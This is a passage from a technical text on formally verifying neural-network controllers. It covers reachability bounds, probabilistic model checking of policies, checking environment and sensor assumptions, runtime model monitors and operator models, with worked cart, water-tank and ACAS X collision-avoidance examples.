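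Next, OVERT replaces v = sin θ with straight-line upper and lower bounds. Between 1 and 1.2 the sine curve is concave, so the chord joining its end points lies below it and every tangent lies above it. The chord and the tangent at 1.1 are less than 0.005 apart. On the longer interval from 0 to π/2, one chord and one tangent would be up to 0.26 apart, so OVERT uses several line segments where necessary. In the experiments, Sidrane and colleagues kept the relative error below 2 per cent.

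All the constraints, including those for the network, are now linear or split into linear cases. OVERT passes them to a mixed-integer optimiser, a program that finds the smallest or largest value of a linear expression when some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 0 or 1 and selects its case. Four runs of the optimiser, to minimise and maximise θ′ and ω′, give a box that contains all possible next states. After the first step, θ lies between 1 and 1.22. The next step starts from this box, with new bounds on the sine.

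OVERT also allows for rounding errors. It moves each line outwards by a small margin, and it uses the bound the optimiser has proved instead of the best solution it has found. But OVERT doesn't allow for errors in the equations, which only approximate the pendulum's continuous motion.

### Why the bounds loosen with the horizon

Putting a box around a region adds states that the system cannot reach, and the next step carries these along and adds more. This is called the wrapping effect. Suppose a system with two variables rotates its state by 45 degrees around the origin at every step, and the start region is a square centred there. After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest box around it has sides √2 times as long. Each later step rotates the previous box and encloses it in another, again with sides √2 times as long. After eight steps the true region is back where it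 began, but the computed box has sides 16 times as long as the true region's.

Wider boxes also cover more of the sine curve and leave more ReLU cases undecided, so the bounds at each step are looser and take longer to compute.

The remedy is to put several steps into one optimisation problem, with no boxes in between. As in bounded model checking, each step adds another copy of the network, so this works only for short stretches. OVERT therefore computes a box at every step, which it also needs for bounding the sine, and at a few chosen steps replaces the box with the tighter result of a multi-step problem. On the pendulum, one-step boxes alone were too loose to prove the property. With multi-step problems at steps 10, 20 and 25, OVERT proved it in 99 seconds. For a second pendulum network with layers twice as wide, computing the boxes alone took less than 4 minutes, and combining them with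 multi-step problems took just under 12.

If a team needs only the verdict, it is usually faster to use the optimiser to search directly for a run that ends in an unsafe state. This took 77 seconds on the pendulum. On a four-variable system whose network has three hidden layers of 100 neurons, it cut the running time from over 18 hours to under 9 minutes.

Sidrane and colleagues compared OVERT with NNV, a tool for continuous-time systems that they had adapted to discrete time steps. During the first 20 steps of the pendulum, NNV's regions were up to three or four orders of magnitude wider than OVERT's. After that, NNV's regions no longer contained the true states, probably because of numerical errors. This is weak evidence against NNV, since they had adapted the tool themselves. But it suggests a quick way to test any such tool, by simulating some runs and checking whether they stay inside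 the computed regions.

The start region can also be split into smaller boxes, which the verifier can process in parallel. Sidrane and colleagues found in preliminary trials that splitting tightened the results. Halving the range of each variable gives 4 boxes for the pendulum but 64 for a system with six variables.

Such a proof covers only the steps the verifier computes, unless the region computed for some step lies entirely inside the start region. In that case, every later state belongs to a region already computed, so the proof extends to runs of any length.

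### From a decision process to a Markov chain

A Markov decision process is a transition system in which each action has a probability distribution over the next states. Write P(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Once a policy π is fixed, no choice of action remains, and the system moves at random with the probabilities

P^π(s, s′) = P(s, π(s), s′).

Such a system is called a Markov chain. It serves as the restricted system, and the verifier now checks whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state stays below a bound p_u.

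For a horizon of k steps, this probability follows from a short recursion. Let pₖ(s) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps from s. It is 1 if s is unsafe. If s is safe, p₀(s) is 0, and for larger k

pₖ(s) = Σ P^π(s, s′) · pₖ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′.

Random outcomes can come from faults in the machine. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider controllers whose actions sometimes fail or happen twice. Suppose the original cart, with whole-number positions, carries out "go" twice in one step with probability 0.01, and each single move is equally likely to cover 1 or 2 positions. From position 2, a double move ends at 5 or 6 in three cases out of four, so the policy, which is safe without faults, has a 0.0075 probability of an accident on each visit to position 2.

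For continuous states, Bacci and Parker combine these probabilities with cells. They split each box into parts until the network picks the same action everywhere in each part. The parts can lead to different places, and the abstraction doesn't record which part the state is in, so they treat the part as a nondeterministic choice and compute the probability of failure for the worst choice. The result is an upper bound on the true probability of failure within k steps. The aircraft study similarly computes the highest probability of reaching an unsafe cell when any permitted action may occur.

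### Randomised policies

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a policy that picks its actions at random. The network's outputs z₁, …, zₙ then determine the probability of each action through the softmax function, which gives action j the probability

e^(zⱼ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ)).

Such a policy also induces a Markov chain. The probability of a step from s to s′ is the sum, over all actions, of the probability that the policy picks the action times the probability that the action leads to s′.

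It is tempting to keep only the most likely action in each state, because the policy is then deterministic again. As a check on a randomised policy, this is unsound. Suppose the cart has no faults, but at position 3 its policy picks "go" with probability 0.001 and "back" otherwise. Half of the "go" moves from 3 end at 5, so each visit carries a risk of 0.0005. The probability of at least one accident in 1,000 visits is

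1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

If "back" is equally likely to move the cart or leave it in place, the cart spends about half its steps at position 3. At one decision per second, 1,000 visits take just over half an hour. A verifier that keeps only the most likely action removes "go" at position 3 and computes an accident probability of zero.

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, found the same contrast in a trained policy. Their program starts at the initial state, runs the network on each state it reaches, and adds a step for every action with positive probability. It then passes the finished Markov chain to Storm, a program that computes such probabilities. In one test, a simplified version of the video game Crazy Climber, the player has to avoid falling objects. The probability of a collision was 0 when the chain included only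 the most likely actions and 1 when it included all actions.

The second figure may be less serious than it sounds, because the property had no time limit. Over an unlimited run, even a tiny risk per step can add up to certainty, as it does for the cart. A verdict about a randomised policy is therefore hard to interpret without a horizon, such as the number of decisions in the machine's service life. In the other two environments, Freeway and Avoidance, both methods gave the same probabilities, so the shortcut does not always distort the result.

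The full calculation takes longer. For Crazy Climber, it covered 40,960 states in 22 minutes, while the shortcut covered 8,192 states in under 3 minutes. In all four measurements that Gross and Spieker report, the randomised policy reached as many states as the model of the whole environment contained. This is expected because softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so permitting every action the policy might pick would reproduce the full system.

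A simple solution is to deploy the deterministic version of the policy, which always takes the action with the largest output. A proof about the most likely actions then applies to the deployed policy. But this changes the policy, so the team has to check that it still performs its task.

### Intervals of probabilities

In a continuous state space, a randomised policy may give an action a different probability at every point of a cell. An interval abstraction records the lowest and highest of these probabilities. Suppose that, within a cell, the network's output for "back" is always 0 and its output for "go" ranges from −7.6 to −6.2. Softmax then gives "go" a probability between 0.0005 and 0.002. If half of the "go" moves end in an accident, the risk of an accident is between 0.00025 and 0.001 per visit, and between 22 and 63 per cent over 1,000 visits.

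Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build such abstractions for neural policies in deterministic environments. An optimiser finds the smallest and largest output for each action in a cell. For the highest probability of an action, one combines its largest output with the smallest outputs of all the others. (The printed formula uses 1 minus the smallest outputs, which looks like a misprint. For two actions whose outputs are both 0, it gives an upper bound of 0.27, but the true probability is 0.5.)

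If any action's interval is wider than a chosen threshold, they split the cell. To choose the cut, they sample the policy at 1,000 points and look for the line that best separates high probabilities from low ones. A poor cut makes the abstraction larger than necessary but can't make it unsound, because the final intervals come from the optimiser.

The table shows results for a car that follows another at a distance and must not pass it within seven steps. "Merged" means that the program reused an earlier region whenever a new one lay inside it.

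| Cell shape | Threshold | Merged | Regions | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 593 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Rectangles | 0.5 | no | 3,981 | 0.17 | 64 |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | yes | 1,522 | 0.084 | 85 |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | no | 11,334 | 0.040 | 176 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | no | 7,609 | 0.031 | 152 |

Every row is a valid upper bound, so the true probability is at most 0.031 and the first row overstates it at least twentyfold. A high bound from a coarse abstraction is therefore not evidence that a policy is dangerous. The horizons were also short. Bacci and Parker chose roughly the longest they could check in three hours, which was 20 steps for a bouncing ball, 7 for the car and 6 for a pendulum.

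The cart example had a single cell and no further choices, but in general the abstraction also contains a choice of which part of a cell the state is in, so lower bounds need more care. Bacci and Parker warn that combining the worst choice with the lowest probabilities does not necessarily give a lower bound, because the actual start state may lie in a harmless part of the cell. To get a valid lower bound, the verifier has to combine the lowest probabilities with the most favourable choice, and count a cell as unsafe only if all its states are unsafe.

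### Predicate abstraction with probabilities

In 2026, Vinzent and colleagues extended policy predicate abstraction to probabilistic models that are finite but too large to enumerate. The policy is deterministic, but each operator has a probability distribution over updates. Several operators may share a label, so an action can have both random and nondeterministic outcomes. A policy is unsafe if, from some start state and for some way of resolving the nondeterminism, the probability of reaching an unsafe state, with no time limit, exceeds a threshold p_u.

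In the abstraction, an operator leads from a group of states to a distribution over groups. Computing these steps takes little longer than before, because each operator has few possible updates.

Checking whether an alarm is real is much harder. A counterexample is now a set of unsafe paths whose probabilities add up to more than p_u, so if p_u is 0.5, a single path with probability 0.3 is not enough. This makes a new kind of false alarm possible. Suppose one start group contains positions 0 and 1, and the abstraction has two unsafe paths from it with probability 0.3 each. If a real run can follow the first path only from 0 and the second only from 1, the total in the abstraction is 0.6, although the risk from either position is 0.3. The algorithm then adds a predicate that separates the two start states.

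To test an alarm, the algorithm collects unsafe paths, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds p_u. It first looks, without using the network, for the start state from which the largest share of this total is possible. It uses the network only if that share still exceeds p_u, to check whether the policy would follow those paths. As in the version without probabilities, the check can miss a real counterexample, but the algorithm still ends with a correct verdict.

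A user who has no particular p_u in mind can let the program search for one. The program changes p_u in steps of 0.05, keeps the predicates it has found, and narrows an interval that contains the true worst-case probability.

Vinzent and colleagues tested this search on 32 tasks from Blocksworld, the 8-puzzle and Transport, again with a limit of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory per task. They changed the safety conditions so that random events affect safety. In Blocksworld, for example, blocks drop onto the table at random, and having too many there at once is unsafe. The accompanying table gives some of the results.

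| Task (neurons per layer) | Applicability filter | Bounds on the probability | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 blocks, cost-aware (16) | no | 0.34 to 0.36 | 44 |
| 4 blocks, cost-aware (16) | yes | 0.34 to 0.42 | over the limit |
| 4 blocks, cost-ignoring (64) | no | 0.17 to 0.19 | 7,553 |
| 6 blocks, cost-ignoring (32) | no | 0.27 to 0.30 | 14,227 |
| 8 blocks, cost-ignoring (32) | no | 0.95 to 1 | 31,376 |
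| Transport (16) | no | 0.10 to 1 | over the limit |

The search finished on 16 of the 32 tasks and left an interval narrower than 0.3 on five others. With applicability filtering, it finished on only 4 of 13, partly because counterexamples there often consist of very many improbable paths. On eight tasks, with and without the filter, the algorithm had to collect more than 10,000 paths.

Vinzent and colleagues fairly describe the bounds as non-trivial, but none of them would support putting a policy into service. On 10 of the 16 finished tasks, an unsafe state was at least 95 per cent likely in the worst case. The lowest upper bound was 0.19, and every policy had a lower bound of at least 0.1. The experiments therefore do not show whether the method can prove a risk as low as one in a million for a policy that is that safe. I expect this to be difficult, because improbable paths slow the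 algorithm down.

Checking whether the risk stays below a loose bound can take less time than estimating the risk precisely. For one policy with four blocks, proving a bound of 0.5 directly took 399 seconds, while the search took 1,145 seconds to narrow the probability to between 0.27 and 0.28.

Vinzent and colleagues compared their method with five probabilistic model checkers, including Storm, by translating the policies into the checkers' input languages. The checkers ran out of time or memory on every task except one, which Storm solved in 180 seconds and the new method in less than 80. As with nuXmv, the translation makes the network part of the model. Gross and Spieker avoid this by running the network separately and giving Storm only the finished chain. The experiments did not include their approach, which would probably run out of memory on the larger tasks. Where the reachable states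 fit in memory, though, it is simpler and gives the probability itself instead of an interval.

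## Checking the assumptions about the environment

A safety proof applies to the machine only if the model contains every step the machine can take from a reachable state. Analysing the model cannot show that it does, because the analysis has no other information about the machine. The evidence has to come from engineering knowledge, tests and measurements during operation.

### A missing outcome

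The first cart's policy, which picks "go" only at positions 0 to 2, is safe in the model because "go" moves the cart at most 2 positions. If the real cart sometimes slides 3 positions on a wet rail, it can move from position 2 to position 5, where the rails are broken. Enumeration, bounded model checking and predicate abstraction still correctly find no unsafe run in the model, because it has no step from 2 to 5.

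A mechanical limit, such as a stop that catches the cart after two positions, is the best evidence that the list of outcomes is complete. Test runs are weaker evidence because they include only the outcomes that happened to occur. If 1 in 10,000 "go" moves covers 3 positions, there is about a 90 per cent chance that 1,000 test moves will include none of these long moves, but a cart that makes a million "go" moves in service will make about 100 of them.

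Tests are more informative if they target the assumptions. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend testing a component close to the limits of where its guarantees hold. For the cart, this means trying "go" on wet, worn and sloping rails instead of repeating it on dry rails.

Once someone notices the long move, they can fix the model by adding an operator that lets "go" advance the cart by 3. The proof for the usual policy then correctly fails, but so do the proofs for many other policies. Of the 128 possible policies, 64 pick "back" at position 0 and never leave position 0, so they are safe however far "go" can move the cart. The table shows how many of the other 64 are safe.

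| Longest "go" move in the model | Safe policies that leave position 0 |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 32 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 |

The remaining policies also achieve less. With moves of up to 3, a safe policy that leaves 0 has to pick "back" at 2. Since "back" may leave the cart where it is, no such policy is guaranteed to reach position 3, whereas the original policy always reached it within three steps. If the real cart never slides that far, the team has ruled out 20 usable policies unnecessarily, so it is not sensible to add every conceivable outcome as a precaution.

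### Bounds on disturbances

Wind, friction and slopes change the effect of an action by varying amounts, and a model usually sets a limit on the change. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) describes a typical pattern in which the controller picks a command u, the machine carries out some value between u − Δ and u + Δ, and the proof must hold for every value in that range.

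On the continuous track, the cart's network picks "go" only up to 2.5, so the cart gets no further than 4.5. Wind that lengthens a "go" move by less than 0.5 is therefore harmless. To prove this, the verifier would have to split the cell from 2 to 3, because it otherwise allows "go" anywhere in the cell. But the wind may also blow while the policy picks "back". In the model, a "back" move can leave the cart in place, so pushes of only 0.01 per step can add up and carry it from 4.5 to 5 in 50 steps. The proof works only if "back" always moves the cart back at least as far as the wind can push it forward.

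Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, work out the cost of such bounds for a water tank. The controller sets the net inflow f at least once every ε seconds, and the level x must not exceed m. With perfect equipment, the inflow is safe if f ≤ (m − x)/ε. Now suppose that the measured level xₛ is off by up to u, that the actual flow is up to d times the commanded one, and that the clock runs slow by up to a fraction c. The limit becomes

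f ≤ (m − xₛ − u)(1 − c) / (dε).

For a 100-litre tank with a measured level of 98 litres and a control interval of 2 seconds, the first limit is 1 litre per second. A sensor error of half a litre, 10 per cent too much flow and a clock that is 5 per cent slow reduce the limit to 0.65 litres per second.

Data sheets and measurements can justify these bounds for working equipment, but if a valve sticks open, the level rises faster than the model allows. The verification still needs some bound, because no controller can guarantee safety if the machine may deviate from the model without limit.

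### The true state behind a sensor reading

The restricted system uses the action the policy picks for the true state, but the deployed controller only has the sensor reading. If the reading can be off by up to e, the verifier can permit, in each state, every action the policy picks for some reading within e of the true value.

Suppose the cart's position sensor can be off by 1. At position 3 the sensor may read 2, so the usual policy may pick "go" and send the cart to 5. A policy that picks "go" only at readings 0 and 1 is safe, because it can pick "go" only at true positions up to 2, and the cart gets no further than 4.

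Engineers can justify the bound e by calibrating the sensor against an independent measurement. If the sensor later drifts beyond that bound, the error may be hard to notice. A sensor that always reads one position too low still reports moves of the correct length, so successive readings agree with each other and with the model. A fixed marker on the track would expose the offset. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) point out more generally that a monitor cannot measure the true values on which the model's accuracy depends, so it has to infer them from how other readings change over time.

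### Controllers that see images

A camera image has no simple error bound, because it also depends on lighting, skid marks and much else that the state leaves out. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso et al., 2021) examines a network that keeps a taxiing Cessna on the runway using a camera on the wing. The network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ from a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. A proof needs the set of images that the camera might produce in each state, but nobody can list all the pixel patterns that look like a runway.

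The researchers therefore trained a second network, a generator, to produce such images. The generator takes p, θ and two latent variables, extra inputs that represent variation such as whether a centre-line dash is visible. It was trained against a third network, which was trained to distinguish the generator's images from the training images. Because most verification tools cannot handle this type of generator, the researchers trained a simpler ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 nodes to imitate it.

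They then fed the simpler generator's output into the controller. The joined network has four inputs instead of 128, and a verifier can analyse it much like a policy that reads the state directly. They divided the ranges of p and θ into 16,384 cells and computed the smallest and largest steering angle for each cell, over all permitted values of the latent variables. The proof therefore covers images that vary from one step to the next in any way the generator allows.

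The aircraft provably stays on the runway, wherever on it the aircraft starts, if its initial heading error is reasonably small. The analysis was inconclusive for cells near the edge where the aircraft points outwards, probably because it has no time to turn. From any position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region around the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

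All this assumes that the generator covers the real images. To test the assumption, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image that the generator can produce. They call the share of images within a chosen distance recall, and it helps to compare generators. They used it to identify one that mostly left out the centre-line dashes. But the proof applies to a real image only if the generator can produce it exactly, so a small distance is not enough.

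The training images also came from a flight simulator and showed a single 200-metre stretch of one runway. The researchers left other weather conditions and times of day to future work. They narrowed the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator often produced images with artefacts near the edges. This hardly changed the recall, but it removed 36 per cent of the combinations of latent values from the proof. Before relying on such a result, a team should at least compute the same distances for images from the real camera. Large distances would show that the generator fails to reproduce some features of real images.

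### Other agents that adapt

Other vehicles may change their behaviour in response to the policy. A proof in a nondeterministic model still holds if the model contains every move they can make in each state, because the proof covers every way they could choose among these moves. A proof for the full system covers controllers with memory for the same reason.

The proof can fail if the modeller has left out moves that other agents could make but have not made yet. Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 paper uses the example of an aircraft that avoids a collision by flying in a circle while the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed. Bak and Tran made the same assumption about the intruder in their ACAS Xu analysis. But a pilot who sees the first aircraft begin to circle may well turn too. Recordings of traffic without circling aircraft would not contain this reaction, so it might first appear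 after deployment, as a flight path that the model does not allow.

Assumptions about probabilities fail even more easily than assumptions about which moves are possible. Suppose that drivers cut in front of a test vehicle in 1 per cent of encounters. If they learn that it always brakes, the rate may rise to 5 per cent. A risk bound computed from the old rate then no longer holds, although the model still includes every move. The change shows only in the frequencies, so the team has to compare them before and after deployment, and again after each change to the policy.

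A safety proof is often impossible if the model allows other vehicles to make every physically possible move, since one could ram even a stationary vehicle. Limits on speed and turning rate are easier to defend than assumptions about drivers' habits. Assumptions about the machine's operators are also easier to defend when they describe physical limits rather than habits.

### From the simulator to the hardware

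A simulator is also a model. It is often too complicated for a solver, but it can run a policy many times. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) uses such runs to obtain statistical guarantees. The method draws random scenarios, each with a start state and a sequence of disturbances, and simulates the policy for a fixed number of steps. If the policy violates a safety constraint or falls below the claimed performance in a scenario, the method adds that scenario to the training set, then trains and tests the policy again. If a test finds no such scenario, the probability of drawing one is at most 1 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence.

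The reasoning is simplest when the number of scenarios drawn is fixed. If more than 1 per cent of scenarios were bad, the chance of drawing n independent scenarios with no bad ones would be below 0.99ⁿ, which is less than 1 per cent for n = 459.

This guarantee is weaker than a proof, which rules out every unsafe run of the model, because it still allows one scenario in 100 to end in a violation. It also depends on how the scenarios are drawn, so a user who always starts the machine from the same bad state could see it fail every time. The confidence level applies only to a single test. If a team retrains and retests ten unsafe policies, the chance that at least one passes can be almost 10 per cent, unless the team makes each test stricter. However, the method works with networks and simulators that no solver could handle.

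Curcio and colleagues trained policies to balance a pole on a cart and to fly a four-rotor drone. They compared the policies with a simpler controller that had a mathematical safety certificate for a linear model of each machine. The policies' start regions, which had a statistical guarantee, were 6 times as large as the controller's certified region for the cart and 224 times as large for the drone.

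In a detailed simulator from the quadrotor's manufacturer, the certified controller performed about as well as the two neural policies. On the real quadrotor, with a large fan blowing at it, the certified controller failed and the neural policies completed the course. Curcio and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the mismatch between the model and the real quadrotor. The certificate was still correct for the linear model, which left out nonlinear effects and disturbances. The experiment does not show that statistical guarantees transfer better than proofs, because the controllers also differed.

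The statistical guarantees did not always transfer either. Quadrotor policies from the first stage of training had passed the statistical test for a smaller region, but none completed the course in the manufacturer's simulator. The course may have taken them outside that region, so the result does not contradict the guarantee. Curcio and colleagues suggest using the size of the verified region as a sign that a policy is ready for deployment. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from two machines and few runs. They leave closer links to real-world guarantees to future work. For now, a team that wants a statistical guarantee about the machine itself has to test the machine. Even 459 independent runs without a failure would support the 1 per cent bound only for the conditions of those runs.

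### Monitoring the model during operation

A monitor can check during operation whether the machine's behavior still fits the model. ModelPlex (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) creates monitors that test whether the model contains a step from each measured state to the next. By the induction in the transfer argument, a run that begins in a permitted start state is safe as long as every step passes.

For the water tank with perfect equipment, the monitor checks that

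−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f·t, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t ≤ ε,

where x and x⁺ are the levels before and after the step, f is the inflow and t is the time between the measurements. A theorem prover derives this condition from the model and proves that any step that meets it is a step of the model. During operation, the monitor only has to insert numbers. It calculates with intervals, so rounding can cause a false alarm but cannot let a bad step pass.

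Simplex, an older design, also uses a monitor to decide when a verified controller should take over from an unverified one. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex monitors, unlike Simplex's, are proved correct and check the whole model, including the physics. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extend the proofs to the executable code, so safety depends only on whether the model of the physical environment is faithful. They tested the resulting controller and monitors on commodity robots.

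Whether an alarm comes in time depends on what has gone wrong. A controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the motors or valves, so a safe fallback command can replace a bad one. A model monitor detects a deviation only from its physical effects, which can't be undone. For this case, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) prove that the fallback would have kept the system safe if it had acted at the start of the deviating step, before the monitor could detect the deviation.

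If the cart slides from 0 to 3, it is still safe when the monitor reports that the step is not in the model, so the team can stop the cart and correct the model. But once the cart has reached position 2, the policy never takes it below 2 again, so every later "go" starts at 2. If the first slide of 3 positions happens then, the cart ends up on the broken rails, and the monitor reports the step too late to prevent it.

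ModelPlex also offers a prediction monitor that acts earlier. Before a command takes effect, it checks whether any deviation within an assumed bound could take the system out of the inductive invariant before the next check. If the bound allows for one extra position, the monitor allows "go" at 0 and 1 but blocks it at 2. This protects the cart from the slide only because the bound covers it, and it restricts the cart's movement as much as adding the longer move to the model would.

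Monitors also need some tolerance, since noisy sensors would otherwise trigger constant alarms. Zheng and colleagues suggest using tests to set this tolerance, but they stress that the results are not formal guarantees. No monitor of this kind can detect a mistake in the unsafe condition. If the rails at position 4 are also broken but the condition omits them, the cart can run onto them through steps that all fit the model.

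## Modelling the human operator

The restricted system contains only the steps that the policy picks. If a person can override the policy, ignore it or carry out its commands late, the machine also takes steps that the restriction removed, so a proof about the restricted system no longer covers every run. The verifier then needs an operator model, which states what the person may do and how late. ("Operator" here means a person, not one of the guarded rules that define the actions.)

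### Steps that an operator adds

Let O(s) be the set of actions that the operator may carry out in state s instead of the policy's choice. The system to check is

T^(π,O) = {(s, l, s′) ∈ T | l = π(s) or l ∈ O(s)}.

The restricted transition system contains the policy's steps and every step the operator model allows. If people can do things that no action in T describes, such as holding the cart in place by hand, the modeller has to add those steps to T first.

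The cart's usual policy picks "go" at positions 0 to 2 and "back" from 3 on. The table shows what happens when different operators share control with it.

| What the operator may do | Reachable positions | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold the cart in place, anywhere | 0 to 4 | safe |
| Press "back" anywhere | 0 to 4 | safe |
| Press "go" at 0, 1 or 2 | 0 to 4 | safe |
| Press "go" anywhere | 0 to 6 | unsafe |

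Holding the cart only adds a step from each position to itself. Pressing "go" at 0, 1 or 2 adds no steps, because the policy already picks "go" there. But an operator who may press "go" anywhere can send the cart from 3 to 5, onto the broken rails.

The same operator can be harmless with one policy and dangerous with another. The policy that picks "back" at 0 and "go" everywhere else is safe only if nothing moves the cart off 0. If an operator presses "go" once at 0, an action the table lists as safe, the policy then drives the cart onto the broken rails. Overrides can take the machine into states that the policy would never reach by itself, so the verifier has to analyse the network's choices in those states too.

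### Commands carried out late

Suppose the operator carries out each of the usual policy's commands one step late. The policy picks "go" at position 2, but the cart is at 4 by the time the operator presses the button. The cart can therefore run from 0 to 2, 4 and 6.

As with the controller that repeats its previous action, the verifier adds the memory to the state. In the pair (x, m), m is now the pending command, which the operator is about to carry out. The steps are

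(x, m) → (x′, π(x)) whenever (x, m, x′) is in T.

The operator carries out m, and the policy's current choice becomes the next pending command. If nothing is pending at the start, the cart waits for one step, and the unsafe path is

(0, none) → (0, go) → (2, go) → (4, go) → (6, back).

A policy that picks "go" only at 0 is safe despite the delay, because the cart gets no further than 4. A policy that also picks "go" at 1 is unsafe, because the cart can then move from 0 to 1, then 3, then 5. If the operator is late only some of the time, the model has to allow both the pending command and the current one in every state. The policy that picks "go" only at 0 is safe in this model too.

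Longer delays make the model grow quickly because it has to store every pending command. With 17 possible commands, one decision per second and a delay of five seconds, each physical state has about 1.4 million combinations of pending commands. The modeller can instead store a clock and let the operator do anything within some limit until the clock runs out. This over-approximates the delay, so the policy has to cope with worse behaviour.

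### Safe regions for ACAS X

In aircraft collision avoidance, the policy only gives advice, and the pilot flies the aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration began developing the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS, in the 1970s. Its designated successor is ACAS X, one version of which is ACAS Xu. ACAS X is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. For a single intruder, it can issue 16 vertical advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", plus "clear of conflict".

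Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, worked out a safe region for each advisory. It consists of the relative positions and speeds from which the advisory prevents a near collision however the pilot follows it, within these assumptions:

- The pilot begins to comply within 5 seconds, and then accelerates at g/4 or more until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed (g is the acceleration due to gravity).
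- For an advisory that strengthens an earlier one, the limits are 3 seconds and g/3.
- Until the pilot complies, the aircraft may accelerate up or down by as much as a set limit, usually g/2.
- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.

The third assumption has a large effect. Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. In the worst case, the pilot pushes the nose down at g/2 for 5 seconds. The aircraft loses about 200 feet and is then sinking at 80 feet per second. The pilot then pulls up at g/4, but takes another 10 seconds to stop the descent and loses 400 feet more. A pilot who flew level during the delay and then complied would by that time be about 210 feet above the starting height, more than 800 feet higher than in the worst case.

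The safe region for a climb advisory follows from this lowest path. If the intruder stays more than 100 feet below the path whenever it is within 500 feet horizontally, no permitted response can cause a near collision. Jeannin and colleagues proved this with the theorem prover KeYmaera X for any number of successive advisories, provided each is safe when the system issues it. They also derived an equivalent formula that a computer can evaluate quickly. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses their first model, calls the original formula unsuitable for a real aircraft because it quantifies over time and other variables.

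Jeannin and colleagues then compared the regions with the lookup tables of an ACAS X prototype. In about 15 billion of the 196 billion states they checked, the table's advisory failed the safety condition although another advisory would have met it. Many of these counterexamples were harmless, because ACAS X often begins with a mild advisory to avoid disturbing the pilot and strengthens it later if necessary. They therefore defined an advisory as safeable if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe, and checked all 648 billion stored states against a condition for safeability.

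The table shows how the results depend on the pilot. The two delays are how long the pilot takes to follow the first advisory and the second. In the rows with g/2, the pilot may also exceed the required acceleration by up to g/4.

| Delays (seconds) | Free acceleration before complying | Counterexamples (millions) | States where no advisory passes (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 | almost none | 266 | 11.0 |
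| 5 and 7 | almost none | 32 | 11.6 |
| 0 and 1 | g/2 | 399 | 11.0 |
| 5 and 7 | g/2 | 899 | 14.2 |

A state counts as a counterexample only if a better advisory exists, and a slower response leaves fewer states in which one does. The drop from 266 million to 32 million counterexamples therefore does not mean that slow pilots are safer. The last column better reflects the pilot's effect, though it overstates the danger because the condition is sufficient but not necessary for safety.

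The comparison found faults in the table. In one encounter, the table advised a climbing aircraft not to climb, although it would otherwise have missed the intruder. A pilot who levelled off would have had a near collision unless a later advisory corrected the first. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour in simulations and was revising the system. However, the comparison assumed perfect sensors and covered only the states stored in the table, whereas ACAS X interpolates between those states in flight. Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test, not a verification.

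The safe regions do not depend on the tables, so a verifier could also use them as step-wise rules for a neural network. For each part of the state space, it would check whether the network can issue an advisory in a state outside that advisory's safe region. Like the cart's stricter step-wise rule, this check could fail because of states that the system never reaches.

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) drops the assumption that the intruder flies straight. It models the encounter as a game in which the intruder may manoeuvre within bounds, and proves that the pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near collision. Jeannin and colleagues cover every response that complies with the advisory, whereas this proof shows only that a safe response exists. A pilot who complies but picks a poor acceleration may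 therefore still have a near collision.

### A pilot who errs at random

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* assigns probabilities to the pilot's errors. Its networks imitate a collision avoidance table loosely based on ACAS X. Their inputs are the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft and the time until the two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. The state also includes the previous advisory, and each of its nine possible values has its own small network.

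The model advances in steps of one second, and the pilot always flies the previous advisory instead of the current one. The previous advisory therefore plays the role of the cart's pending command. After an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft accelerates

- upwards at g/3 with probability 0.5,
- upwards at g/2 with probability 0.3,
- downwards at g/3 with probability 0.2.

The intruder accelerates at g/8 upwards, at g/8 downwards or not at all, with equal probability.

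As with the cells of the continuous track, a network verifier determines the set A(c) of advisories that are possible somewhere in each cell c. Cells in which a near collision occurs have probability 1. For every other cell, the bound is

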